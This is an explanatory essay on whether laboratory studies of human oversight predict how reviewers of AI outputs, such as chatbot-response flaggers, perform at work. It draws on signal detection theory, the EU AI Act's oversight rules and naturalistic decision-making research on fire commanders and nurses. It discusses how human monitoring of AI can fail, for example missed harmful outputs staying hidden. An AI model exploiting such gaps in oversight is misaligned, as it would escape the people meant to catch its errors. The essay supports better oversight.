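# Do laboratory studies of human oversight predict how reviewers of AI outputs perform under time pressure and ambiguity?

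## What would it mean for a laboratory study to predict how reviewers perform?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which people check an AI system and can correct or stop it. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan that a diagnostic program has marked up and a moderator reading what a chatbot has written. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system and intervene when its outputs create a risk. A reviewer does this for individual outputs and can accept, correct, flag or reject each one.

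Much of the evidence on how well reviewers work comes from laboratory studies, in which researchers choose the items, instructions and conditions. These include online experiments and fixed test sets. Actual reviewing tends to involve quotas, vague rules and consequences for mistakes. Researchers in naturalistic decision-making (the study of how experienced people decide in real settings) hold that experts in such conditions decide differently from people doing laboratory tasks. If they are right, a test score may be a poor guide to how a reviewer does on the job, though how poor depends partly on what one wants to predict.

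### A person who reads chatbot responses

Suppose a company that runs a public chatbot employs a reviewer to flag harmful responses, such as one that explains how to build a weapon or encourages a user to hurt himself. The reviewer works through a queue of responses, each shown with the user's message, and follows a written policy that lists what counts as harmful. Flagged responses go to a senior colleague, who can remove them from the conversation or ask the developers to fix the chatbot. If the reviewer has to get through 1,000 responses in an eight-hour day, there are just under 29 seconds for each one.

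To measure how good this reviewer is, researchers would collect responses they had already labeled harmful or harmless, perhaps half of them harmful to have enough of each kind. They would then ask the reviewer to judge them in one sitting, with clear instructions and no queue.

According to Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer can spot a problem only if the relevant information is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. In the test, the researchers have a good deal of control over all three, since they decide what is on the screen, how long it stays there and how precisely the instructions define harm. In the company, a crowded interface or a short time limit can make a cue easy to overlook, and a loosely worded policy can make it hard to interpret.

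### The basic measures

Scoring a reviewer's judgements requires a ground truth, the correct answers to check them against. The reviewer can flag a harmful response (a hit), let one through (a miss), flag a harmless response (a false alarm) or correctly let one through. These four outcomes come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses them for a person deciding whether to engage a target.

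The hit rate is the share of harmful responses that the reviewer catches, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that the reviewer wrongly flags. Prevalence is the share of all responses that are harmful, so it doesn't depend on the reviewer.

Hit rate alone is a bad measure of skill, because a reviewer can raise it simply by flagging more. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating two quantities. Suppose each response gives the reviewer an impression of harm, stronger on average for harmful responses than for harmless ones, but with some overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion is how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, then

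d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. A second reviewer who catches 90% and wrongly flags 20% has exactly the same d′. So does a third who wrongly flags only 2% and catches about 53%. All three are equally good at telling harmful from harmless. They differ in how readily they flag.

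Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed this framework in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* for people who look for errors in AI outputs. They argue that it also works for unfair outputs, provided someone first chooses a standard of fairness. Without that standard, there is no ground truth from which to calculate a hit rate.

Where should the criterion sit? In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), it depends on the costs and benefits of the outcomes. The standard formula for the criterion with the best expected payoff is

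β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(benefit of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)]

where p is prevalence and β is how many times likelier the evidence must be from a harmful response than from a harmless one before flagging pays. With half the responses harmful, the first bracket equals 1. With 2% harmful it equals 49. A reviewer who follows the payoffs should therefore keep the same criterion in both situations only if misses matter about 49 times more, relative to false alarms, where harm is rare. The same work adds a wrinkle for reviewers who get help from an automatic classifier: the best policy is to hold two criteria, a lower one for items that the classifier has marked and a higher one for the rest.

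How real reviewers respond when harmful items become rare has to be measured. In the arithmetic that follows, we assume that nothing about the reviewer changes.

### The same reviewer, two piles of responses

The reviewer catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In the test, 500 of 1,000 responses are harmful, compared with 20 of 1,000 at work.

| | Test | Work |
|---|---|---|
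| Harmful responses | 500 | 20 |
| Harmful responses caught | 400 | 16 |
| Harmful responses missed | 100 | 4 |
| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Flags that are right | 400 of 450 (89%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Judgements that are right | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 898 of 1,000 (90%) |

Nearly nine in ten of the reviewer's flags are correct in the test, but only one in seven is correct at work. The reviewer's hit rate and false alarm rate are the same in both settings. The share of correct flags falls because the number of harmless items rises from 500 to 980, so a 10% false alarm rate produces 98 false alarms instead of 50. The senior colleague who receives the flags may well mistake this for carelessness.

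Overall accuracy meanwhile rises from 85% to 90%, which shows that it is a poor measure here. A reviewer who never flagged anything at work would be right 98% of the time without catching any errors.

This gap between test and work is easy to correct. Given the hit rate *h*, the false alarm rate *f* and the prevalence *p*, the share of flags that are right is *hp* / [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]. The correction is valid only if *h* and *f* are the same at work as in the test, which the calculation cannot show.

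Checking the prediction is hard because the company rarely has ground truth for the responses its reviewer let through. In the example, four of these 886 responses are harmful. An auditor who reread a random 100 would find none of the four about 62% of the time, and might report a perfect record. Misses mostly stay hidden, while false alarms are found quickly because somebody looks at every flag. Comparing performance on the test with performance at work requires measuring both well, and performance at work is usually measured less well.

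### Three senses of "predict"

A study could predict **the level of performance**, so that reviewers who catch 80% of harmful responses in the test also catch 80% at work. A company needs to know this to estimate how many harmful responses its reviewers will miss. If 2% of a million responses are harmful, reviewers who catch 80% of those 20,000 miss 4,000. If they flag more sparingly at work than in the test and catch only 53%, they miss about 9,400, more than twice the forecast. This could happen even if their sensitivity, or ability to tell harmful responses from harmless ones, were the same in both settings.

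A laboratory study could predict the **ranking of reviewers**, meaning that the best in the test are also the best at work. This is what matters for hiring, promotion and certification. It is also what predictive validity usually means, and researchers commonly express it as a correlation between test scores and performance at work. A correlation doesn't show whether the level of performance is the same in both. If three reviewers catch 90%, 80% and 70% of the errors in the test and 60%, 50% and 40% at work, the test predicts their ranking perfectly but overstates each reviewer's performance by 30 points. If the same three instead catch 70%, 80% and 90% at work, the test predicts their average exactly, but a company that hired the top scorer would get the worst of the three.

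Reviewers' rankings also depend on the measure. One reviewer might have an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and another 90% and 20%. The first ranks lower on hits alone, higher on false alarms alone, and equal on d′.

A laboratory study could predict **the effect of a change**, such as whether an interface that helps in the test also helps at work. Suppose the company tests an interface that highlights the most suspicious sentence in each response, and the hit rate rises from 80% to 88%. If it rises from 50% to 58% at work, the test predicted the 8-point gain exactly, even though its hit rates were 30 points too high. There is reason to expect this fairly often, because both groups in an experiment work under the same artificial conditions, and anything that raises or lowers both groups' hit rates equally doesn't change the difference between them.

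A condition does not drop out of the comparison if it changes how much the interface helps. A highlight that saves reading time might help more under a quota than in an unhurried test. A long written explanation might help people who have time to read it and do nothing for people with 29 seconds. The test could then correctly predict how well reviewers perform without the explanation and still mislead the company about whether to buy it. The test might also predict the direction of the effect but not its size, for example if the interface helps by eight points in one setting and three in the other. That is enough to choose between two designs, but not to work out whether the better one is worth its price.

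The general term for all this is external validity, meaning how far a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a narrower definition from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell: whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. Because this definition concerns only causal effects, a trial could satisfy it completely and still be useless for forecasting a hit rate. But the threats to validity that the guidelines list are relevant to every sense of "predict". They include participants recruited because they were easy to reach, short and well-defined tasks in place of open-ended ones, and test interfaces without distractions, time pressure or organisational context.

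### What the law asks of reviewers

Legislators and companies already count on human review in their laws and policies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific. Its current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's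 output without enough checking. The article sets no hit rate or other numerical threshold.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set their starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The requirements were delayed partly because technical standards were missing. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published by the timeline's October 2026 update, and it concerns quality management.

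Article 14 covers high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and medicine. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because it sometimes produces harmful text, so the chatbot reviewer is not automatically covered. The same kind of reviewing would be covered if the system screened job applicants, for example.

Even among people who study such review, there is some doubt about whether it reduces risk. In *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article, oversight researchers call the Act's way of mandating oversight "at best, empirically naïve". They give the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%, and ask how often the doctors would know when to overrule it.

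Langer and colleagues see two ways to check compliance. An auditor can go through a checklist, asking for example whether there is a stop button and whether the reviewer has been trained. This takes few resources but may establish very little about whether the oversight works. Or researchers can watch overseers monitor a system for a set time and count the faulty outputs they detect and override. In many cases this would be a laboratory study, and Langer and colleagues warn that its results may not carry over to other contexts.

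To show whether oversight is effective, a laboratory study most needs to predict reviewers' absolute level of performance. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), takes "effective" oversight to mean human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An experiment that shows one interface beating another helps a provider choose between them, and an accurate ranking of reviewers helps it choose its staff. But a regulator who wants to know how many faulty outputs get past reviewers needs a hit rate, the share of faulty outputs they flag, that holds at work. The regulator also needs evidence that somebody acts on the flags.

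## What did naturalistic decision-making research find about experts at work?

Naturalistic decision-making (NDM) research is the best-known source of doubt that a hit rate measured in a test will hold at work. The field's founders interviewed fire commanders, nurses and military officers, and found that experts in a hurry rarely compare options, although most decision experiments asked people to compare them. The early research did little to show whether this difference makes laboratory studies poor predictors of performance at work.

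### From an Army programme to a research field

Until the mid-1980s, most decision research took place in laboratories. Experimenters typically gave people a fixed set of options and compared their choices with a mathematical model's recommendations. In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, a report for the US Army, Klein (1997) recalls that attempts to turn this work into training and decision aids had been very disappointing. In 1985 the Army Research Institute began funding research on decisions in conditions closer to those soldiers face.

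One of the early contracts went to Gary Klein, a psychologist with a small company in Ohio. His team chose to study fire commanders, the officers who decide where crews and equipment go at a fire, because they make urgent decisions with lives at stake. The team guessed that commanders would have no time to consider many options and would compare just two. According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's later company, ShadowBox Training, the first fire chief he interviewed said he didn't make decisions at all and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down.

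In July 1988 an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking warplane, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had some of the Navy's most advanced equipment, and the Navy responded to the disaster by starting a research programme on tactical decisions under stress. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, credit the disaster with crystallising the naturalistic decision-making (NDM) movement, although the Army had started its programme three years earlier.

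In September 1989 the Army Research Institute funded a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, where more than 30 researchers from fields as different as weather forecasting and nuclear plant control looked for common ground. The workshop led to a book, *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993). In *Professional Judgments and “Naturalistic Decision Making”*, Ross, Shafer and Klein say the field came together when that book was published. By 1997, according to Klein, the field probably had more than 100 active researchers.

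### What the fire commanders described

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco carried out the study in 1985 and gave the full account in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). They interviewed 26 officers, who each had at least 12 years of experience and averaged 23. The officers described 32 difficult or unusual incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

In these accounts the researchers identified 156 decision points, moments at which the officer could have done something else. The officers estimated that they took less than a minute over 122 of them (78%). Excluding a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week, the figure is 116 of 134 (87%). These times are rough; when an officer said he had acted "immediately", the researchers recorded less than a minute. They later noted that the estimates covered choosing an action but not working out what was going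 on, which was often the most important part of the decision.

At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the usual action without considering alternatives. Officers compared options at only 18 points, and at 11 they had to invent a course of action because the situation was unfamiliar.

Eight of the 18 comparisons came from the pumping station. A tank had ruptured in midwinter, there was no water at the site, and none of the local chiefs had seen anything like it. They argued for days over what to do and finally brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size. They may have argued partly because these were group decisions, but the case also suggests that even veteran officers deliberate when they have no experience with similar fires.

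To avoid leading the officers, the interviewers looked for deliberate comparison first and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none. But the researchers partly constructed the decision points. Officers could seldom name an alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested options themselves. The 81% therefore depends on which moments the researchers counted as decision points, and including many routine ones would make recognition look more common.

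### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein's team built the recognition-primed decision model from the interviews. In this model, an expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks of one action, imagines carrying it out, and does it if they expect it to work.

One incident was a suspected basement fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander saw no smoke at the front, but he went down to the basement and found the laundry chute in flames. He recognised it as a vertical fire, the kind that climbs a shaft. In the model, recognising a situation gives the expert four things, which here were a realistic goal (putting the fire out), the cues to watch (how far up the chute it had climbed), what to expect (his crews would get above it in time) and what to do (send them to the lower floors with hoses to attack it from above).

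In the simplest case the expert then acts. If he has time, he first imagines carrying out the action, which Klein calls mental simulation. Another commander had to free an unconscious driver from a wrecked car. His crew called for the hydraulic cutter, the standard tool, but he had noticed that the roof supports were already severed. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including the angle and where to support the man's back. He went through it at least twice, found no problem and gave the order.

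If the imagined action has a flaw, the expert tries to fix it. If he can't, he moves on to the next most typical action. He takes the first action he finds that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, and never scores several options against each other.

His expectations also help him check whether he has understood the situation. In the apartment building, the crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. The commander walked back to the front and saw smoke coming from under the roof. He pictured how the fire must have climbed to the fourth floor and spread along the corridor. He could no longer put it out quickly, so he called for a second unit and switched his crews to searching for residents. The crews got everyone out, but the building burned.

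Fire officers sometimes react to a mismatch with what they expect before they can explain it. One led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues suggest he was reacting to a combination of heat, quiet and ineffective water that did not match the fires he knew.

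How common is this way of deciding? In his chapter of the 1993 book, Klein gives figures from five studies.

| Who was deciding | Decision points | Share made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, routine decisions included | 156 | 80% |
| Experienced fire commanders, non-routine decisions only | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, non-routine decisions only | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
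| Trainee tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The share of decisions made without comparing options drops from 80% to 58% when researchers count only the non-routine decisions of experienced fire commanders. In two of the six groups, it is below half. The shares are this low partly because Klein counted a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly.

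The design engineers were not under time pressure, yet they relied on recognition about as much as the experienced fire commanders did, so time pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Experience may matter more, but the evidence in the table is weak. The 12-point gap between experienced and novice fire commanders could easily be due to chance, because there were so few decisions in each group.

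Klein expects people to compare options rather than rely on recognition when they have to justify a choice or settle a dispute, or when the problem involves a lot of calculation. He also warns that recognition can cause tunnel vision, for example when an officer is trying to work out the worst thing an enemy might do.

### The critical decision method

The team's interviewing approach developed into the critical decision method, which researchers have since used in dozens of projects. The method builds on the psychologist John Flanagan's 1954 critical incident technique, in which people describe unusual events at work because they remember these better than routine ones.

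In the fire study, an officer first told the story of an incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then drew up a timeline with him and went back over each event, asking what he knew at that moment and how he knew it, what he was trying to achieve, whether he had considered anything else, and how he chose. An interview took about two hours, and analysing each incident took another three to seven hours.

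The interviewers asked officers to recreate what they had seen, heard and thought at a particular moment, rather than simply asking why they had done something. Klein and colleagues hoped this would make the officers' accounts more reliable. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often have little access to the causes of their own behaviour.

The findings still depend on memory, and 13 of the 32 incidents had happened more than a year before the interview. The team also did not at first measure whether two researchers would classify the same decision in the same way. A later check found 87% to 94% agreement, so the researchers were reading the accounts consistently, but the accounts themselves could still be wrong.

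The researchers relied on interviews after trying to ride along on fire calls and finding that serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on call. The interview method is also useful for building tests. Burke and Hendry, in *Decision making on the London incident ground*, used it with London Fire Brigade officers to collect material for assessing officers in simulations.

### Nurses who recognised infections early

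The study of nurses in neonatal intensive care is probably the field's best-known success. Premature babies can quickly develop life-threatening infections. In the opening chapter of the 1993 book, the psychologists Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly report that experienced nurses could recognise the onset of such an infection 24 to 48 hours before laboratory tests confirmed it.

At first the nurses couldn't explain how they recognised infections. Kahneman and Klein describe how Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked them about specific cases to identify the cues they had used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used the findings to create a training programme for new staff.

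This is stronger evidence than the fire study, because a blood test eventually shows whether the baby was infected, while the commanders' judgements mostly can't be checked this way. But interviews about cases that a nurse remembers catching early leave out misses and false alarms. To find out how accurate the nurses were, a hospital would have to ask them for a judgement on every baby before the test results came back.

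### Eight features of natural settings

What do a fire, a hospital ward and a warship have in common? Orasanu and Connolly list eight features of the settings that NDM researchers study:

1. The problem is poorly structured, so people must work out what is happening and what they could do about it.
2. Information is incomplete or unreliable, and the situation may change while people are deciding.
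3. Goals are vague, shift or conflict, as when a commander gives up on saving a building in order to save the people in it.
4. People act several times and learn from the results, like a doctor who prescribes a drug partly to find out which disease the patient has.
5. Time is short, whether that means seconds at a fire or a weekend for a company's strategy.
6. The outcome matters a great deal to the people deciding.
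7. Several people take part, and they may not understand the situation in the same way.
8. An organisation imposes goals and rules that may differ from what the individual would prefer.

Few settings have all eight features in an extreme form. Orasanu and Connolly add that the people they want to understand know their field well, while experimenters often recruit novices.

Experimenters leave these things out because unclear goals or changing conditions make it hard to tell why someone did what they did. But an experiment without them may miss something important. Orasanu and Connolly give an example from biology. A researcher who studied a subspecies of sparrow in the wild found that its territorial song depended on the stage of the breeding cycle. Earlier laboratory work had produced contradictory results and could not have revealed this, because these sparrows don't breed in captivity.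 Orasanu and Connolly also mention judges and parole officers who recommended different sentences in a simulation than in court.

These examples show that laboratory studies can mislead, but not how often they do. The list of features doesn't help much with this either, because it doesn't show how much each feature changes people's performance or in which direction.

### How well do the experts decide?

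Most of this research describes how experts reach decisions and offers much less evidence about how good those decisions are. Klein and colleagues state that they were interested in the commanders' decision process and not in whether the decisions were correct, though they found errors of judgement in some of the incidents.

In one incident, a commander was called to a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign. He first considered the standard rescue harness, but it straps on from the front, and he imagined that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind. His reasoning took less than a minute and fits the model. But the belt was made for a firefighter in a heavy coat,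 and the woman slipped through it and fell. A crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that a simple rope would have been better.

Decisions like this are difficult to score, and NDM researchers usually don't try. Klein explains in his 1997 report that they study tasks with no right answer and treat the experts' strategies as the standard. They mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. This is a sensible way to find people worth learning from, but if experts set the standard, researchers can't discover a mistake that the experts share. This approach also gives no hit rate to compare with one from a test. Years of service can't replace a measure of skill either. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, warns that experience does not automatically turn into expertise.

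A bigger problem in judging whether tests predict performance is that these studies seldom measured the same people both in the laboratory and at work. They compare fire commanders at fires with, say, students choosing between gambles in a laboratory. The people, the task and the setting all differ, so we can't tell which of them explains the difference in how the two groups decide. To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers would have to test the commanders and also score their decisions at real fires.

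Experts may well do better at work than in tests, because the cues they have learned to use are there. One commander in the study could tell from the spongy feel of a roof that a fire was burning underneath it. He also knew that smoke should start to turn white within a minute if the water was reaching the source of the fire. A written test that mentioned only "a roof" and "some smoke" would leave out these details, so his score might understate his skill.

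However, Klein and colleagues thought fire commanders tended to keep fighting a fire after they should have given up on the building. In another chapter of the 1993 book, Klein describes Navy officers in simulated battles who held aircraft in reserve during a massive attack. They barely survived and admitted that holding back had been foolish, but some did it again in the next round.

### A laboratory scientist's objections

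The editors of the 1993 book asked Michael Doherty, an experimental psychologist, to comment on the new field as an outsider. He welcomed its focus on complex decisions and thought the recognition model had considerable promise. But he objected to the way other contributors dismissed laboratory research.

Doherty considered interviews and case studies a good source of hypotheses but a poor way to test them. A commander who remembers only one option may have weighed others unconsciously, just as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules they follow. In the same book, Klein replied that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, and that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in a hidden comparison. He added that a minute seemed too short for such a comparison, and that the commanders firmly denied making any.

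Doherty has the stronger argument, since a person's denial can't settle what goes on outside awareness. The original study was also more cautious than some of the later claims: "we do not present our data as firm evidence supporting our model". But for predicting performance, it hardly matters whether a commander compares options unconsciously, as long as he does the same thing in the test and at the fire.

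Doherty's complaint that NDM "is simply silent on what constitutes an error" matters more here. An experimenter can compare people's answers with the correct ones or with the rules of logic, but it is less clear what standard would show that a fire commander decided well. Doherty also rejected the assumption, which he found in several chapters, that people's everyday decisions are generally adequate. His counterexamples included the Vietnam War and people who live on flood plains without insurance.

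He also defended artificial experiments in general. Gregor Mendel learned how traits are inherited by crossing peas, and James Watson and Francis Crick built models of molecules, and both discoveries apply to life outside the laboratory. An experiment simplifies a situation to find a pattern that its complexity would hide. This is a fair answer to people who dismiss experiments just because they are artificial, but it is less help to someone who needs a numerical prediction. A gardener could not have used Mendel's results to forecast the next year's harvest.

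### The recognition model in the laboratory

Experts who act on the first option that comes to mind need that option to be reasonably good. In 1993 Klein still listed the quality of first options as an open question. Two years later, he and three colleagues tested it in a published laboratory study. They showed four difficult chess positions to each of 16 skilled players, who thought aloud while looking for a good move. The researchers noted the first move each player mentioned, whether or not the player chose it.

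Chess grandmasters had already analysed the positions and awarded points to the moves they considered playable. According to Klein's 1997 report, 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) earned points, compared with 41 of the players' 64 first moves (64%). The players' first ideas were thus far better than random moves, but beating random choice is fairly easy, since even a weak player can rule out most of the legal moves as pointless. More than a third of the first moves earned no points, which would be worrying if the players had acted on them without further thought.

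Unlike the fire study, the chess study had a ground truth that did not depend on what the players thought of their own moves. The researchers could set this standard because they chose the positions. They also kept what matters most in the model, since the players were skilled and the board showed them the same patterns they see in real games. The same is true of several other studies that Klein cites in support of the model, such as one of airline crews handling emergencies in a realistic flight simulator.

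Field and laboratory research therefore differ less sharply than some of the early writing suggests. In a 1997 report, Klein listed a move away from laboratory experiments among the achievements of naturalistic decision-making research, because "artificial tasks with naive subjects do not result in useful findings". That objection applies to particular tasks and participants, and a laboratory experiment can use realistic tasks and experienced participants instead.

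In 2009 Klein made the point more directly with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career running experiments on errors in intuitive judgement. They wrote that there is "no logically necessary connection" between a researcher's choice of field or laboratory and the hypotheses under test. They noted that the recognition model could have come out of a laboratory and that researchers have tested it in one. The model's roots are partly experimental, since the NDM approach grew out of earlier research on how chess masters choose their moves.

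Doherty had suggested that psychologists might get their ideas from experiments and then test them in more natural conditions, reversing the usual order of collecting ideas in the field and testing them in the laboratory. Klein asked for something similar in 2015. He imagined a pill that improves intuitive decisions and works spectacularly in the laboratory. Before approving it, a regulator would still want to know how well it worked in the field, for different groups of people and for those who didn't follow the instructions exactly.

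## Do findings about firefighters and nurses apply to people who review AI outputs?

Fire commanders and neonatal nurses can often trust a first impression because they have learned on the job which impressions turn out to be right. In many other jobs, people never learn this, however long they stay. Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition develops only where the work provides reliable cues and people have enough opportunity to learn them. Some people who review AI outputs come close to meeting both conditions, but others get almost no chance to learn from their mistakes.

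### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Experts notice something familiar in a situation and find the answer in what they remember. On this view, a nurse senses that a baby is ill in much the same way that someone hears that a friend on the phone is tired.

The first condition is that the environment has valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. There are very likely early signs that a burning building will collapse, so a fire commander has something to learn. Traders have very little to learn from when predicting a share price, because the price already reflects any public information that could predict it. The cues don't have to be infallible. Good poker players lose many hands, but good play wins more over time, and people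 can get better at it.

The second condition is enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess masters need about 10,000 hours of practice, but a child can learn to tell dogs from cats with far less. Even veterans meet cases they have had no chance to learn about, such as a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the building's heat shielding.

Feedback can also teach people the wrong thing. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". One of his examples is an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

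Reviewers may face a milder version of this, because their false alarms are discovered much more often than their misses. A reviewer who learned from this feedback would flag less and less, and the drop in complaints would look like improvement.

Reviewers can't rely on how sure they feel because, according to Kahneman and Klein, nothing in the experience of having an intuition shows whether it comes from skill. People tend to feel confident when the information in front of them is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he really knew them. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

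An AI answer can easily be consistent and detailed but wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, confident text makes people accept more errors, but notes that none of the studies it covers tested this directly. If the concern is right, a company that asks reviewers to escalate only the cases they feel unsure about will miss some of the worst errors.

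### Occupations where experience pays off

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, compared occupations in which researchers had found real expertise with occupations in which experienced people performed poorly.

| Research findings | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
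| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Both, depending on the task | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau argued that psychologists had disagreed about experts largely because they studied different kinds. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, while cognitive researchers studied people such as physicists, whose material doesn't change while they study it. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under particular conditions.

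Professionals in the last row's occupations have what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, meaning they are skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others. An auditor may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this, and that neither professionals nor observers can easily tell where the skill ends.

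The lists raise a problem for the AI Act's oversight requirement, which covers hiring and credit scoring. Personnel selectors are in the second row, and Kahneman and Klein describe picking out the few loans that will default as a task with weak cues. People tend to do worse than algorithms at such tasks. In an analysis of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, algorithms beat human judges in 63, lost in eight and did about equally well in the rest. A reviewer in hiring or credit scoring can still catch an obvious fault, such as a file that belongs to someone else. But a reviewer who overrules the AI on a hunch about an applicant could easily make its decisions worse.

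### A contractor who flags chatbot responses

Kahneman and Klein warned that people who supervise algorithms tend to become passive, but they did not assess reviewing as a job. We therefore have to infer whether particular reviewers meet their conditions, though some evidence exists on the training and feedback that reviewers get.

A contractor who flags harmful responses has some valid cues. The text doesn't change during the review, and if a response explains how to build a weapon, the contractor can see that in the text. Other harms depend on the user. For example, whether a reply harms a distressed person depends partly on that person's state of mind, which the contractor can only guess from the conversation.

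Lack of feedback is the bigger problem. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of possible replies. Rating is their main job, but one guide also tells them to escalate potential safety concerns. Contractors who rate or flag an anonymous conversation will rarely find out what the user did next. The only quick feedback available is whether a colleague or supervisor would have made the same judgement.

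How much a contractor can learn from feedback depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation (2026)* discusses how AI companies use people's ratings to train models. Researchers at DeepMind asked raters whether a response broke specific rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", which suggests there was a fact to detect. Anthropic's researchers chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by how much they agreed with others. A contractor can learn to apply a rule if somebody points out mistakes, but without a rule it is harder to see what would count as a mistake.

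Many contractors also say that they lack training. In *AWU-CWA and TechEquity's Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group that both campaign for better conditions, 87% said they were regularly given tasks for which they weren't adequately trained. The figure doesn't show how many errors result. Android Authority reported that a policy change required people who rate answers from Google's AI to rate even technical answers that they lacked the knowledge to judge, and to add a note saying so. Google replied that raters don't only assess content. Still, the policy makes fractionated expertise part of the job, since a rater who reliably spots threats may not know whether a chemistry answer is dangerous.

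Better feedback might help reviewers. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups over about a year as they wrote test conversations with a chatbot and corrected its answers. IBM employed one group, which dealt directly with the researchers. The other worked for an outside service and got all its feedback through an intermediary. The IBM group produced better conversations, though fewer and less varied ones. But it was paid by the hour, while the outside group had a financial incentive for each task, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

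If the model were replaced, the contractor would still know the written policy, but some of their habits could become useless. For example, if the old model's harmful answers tended to be clumsy, the contractor might have learned to relax when the writing was good.

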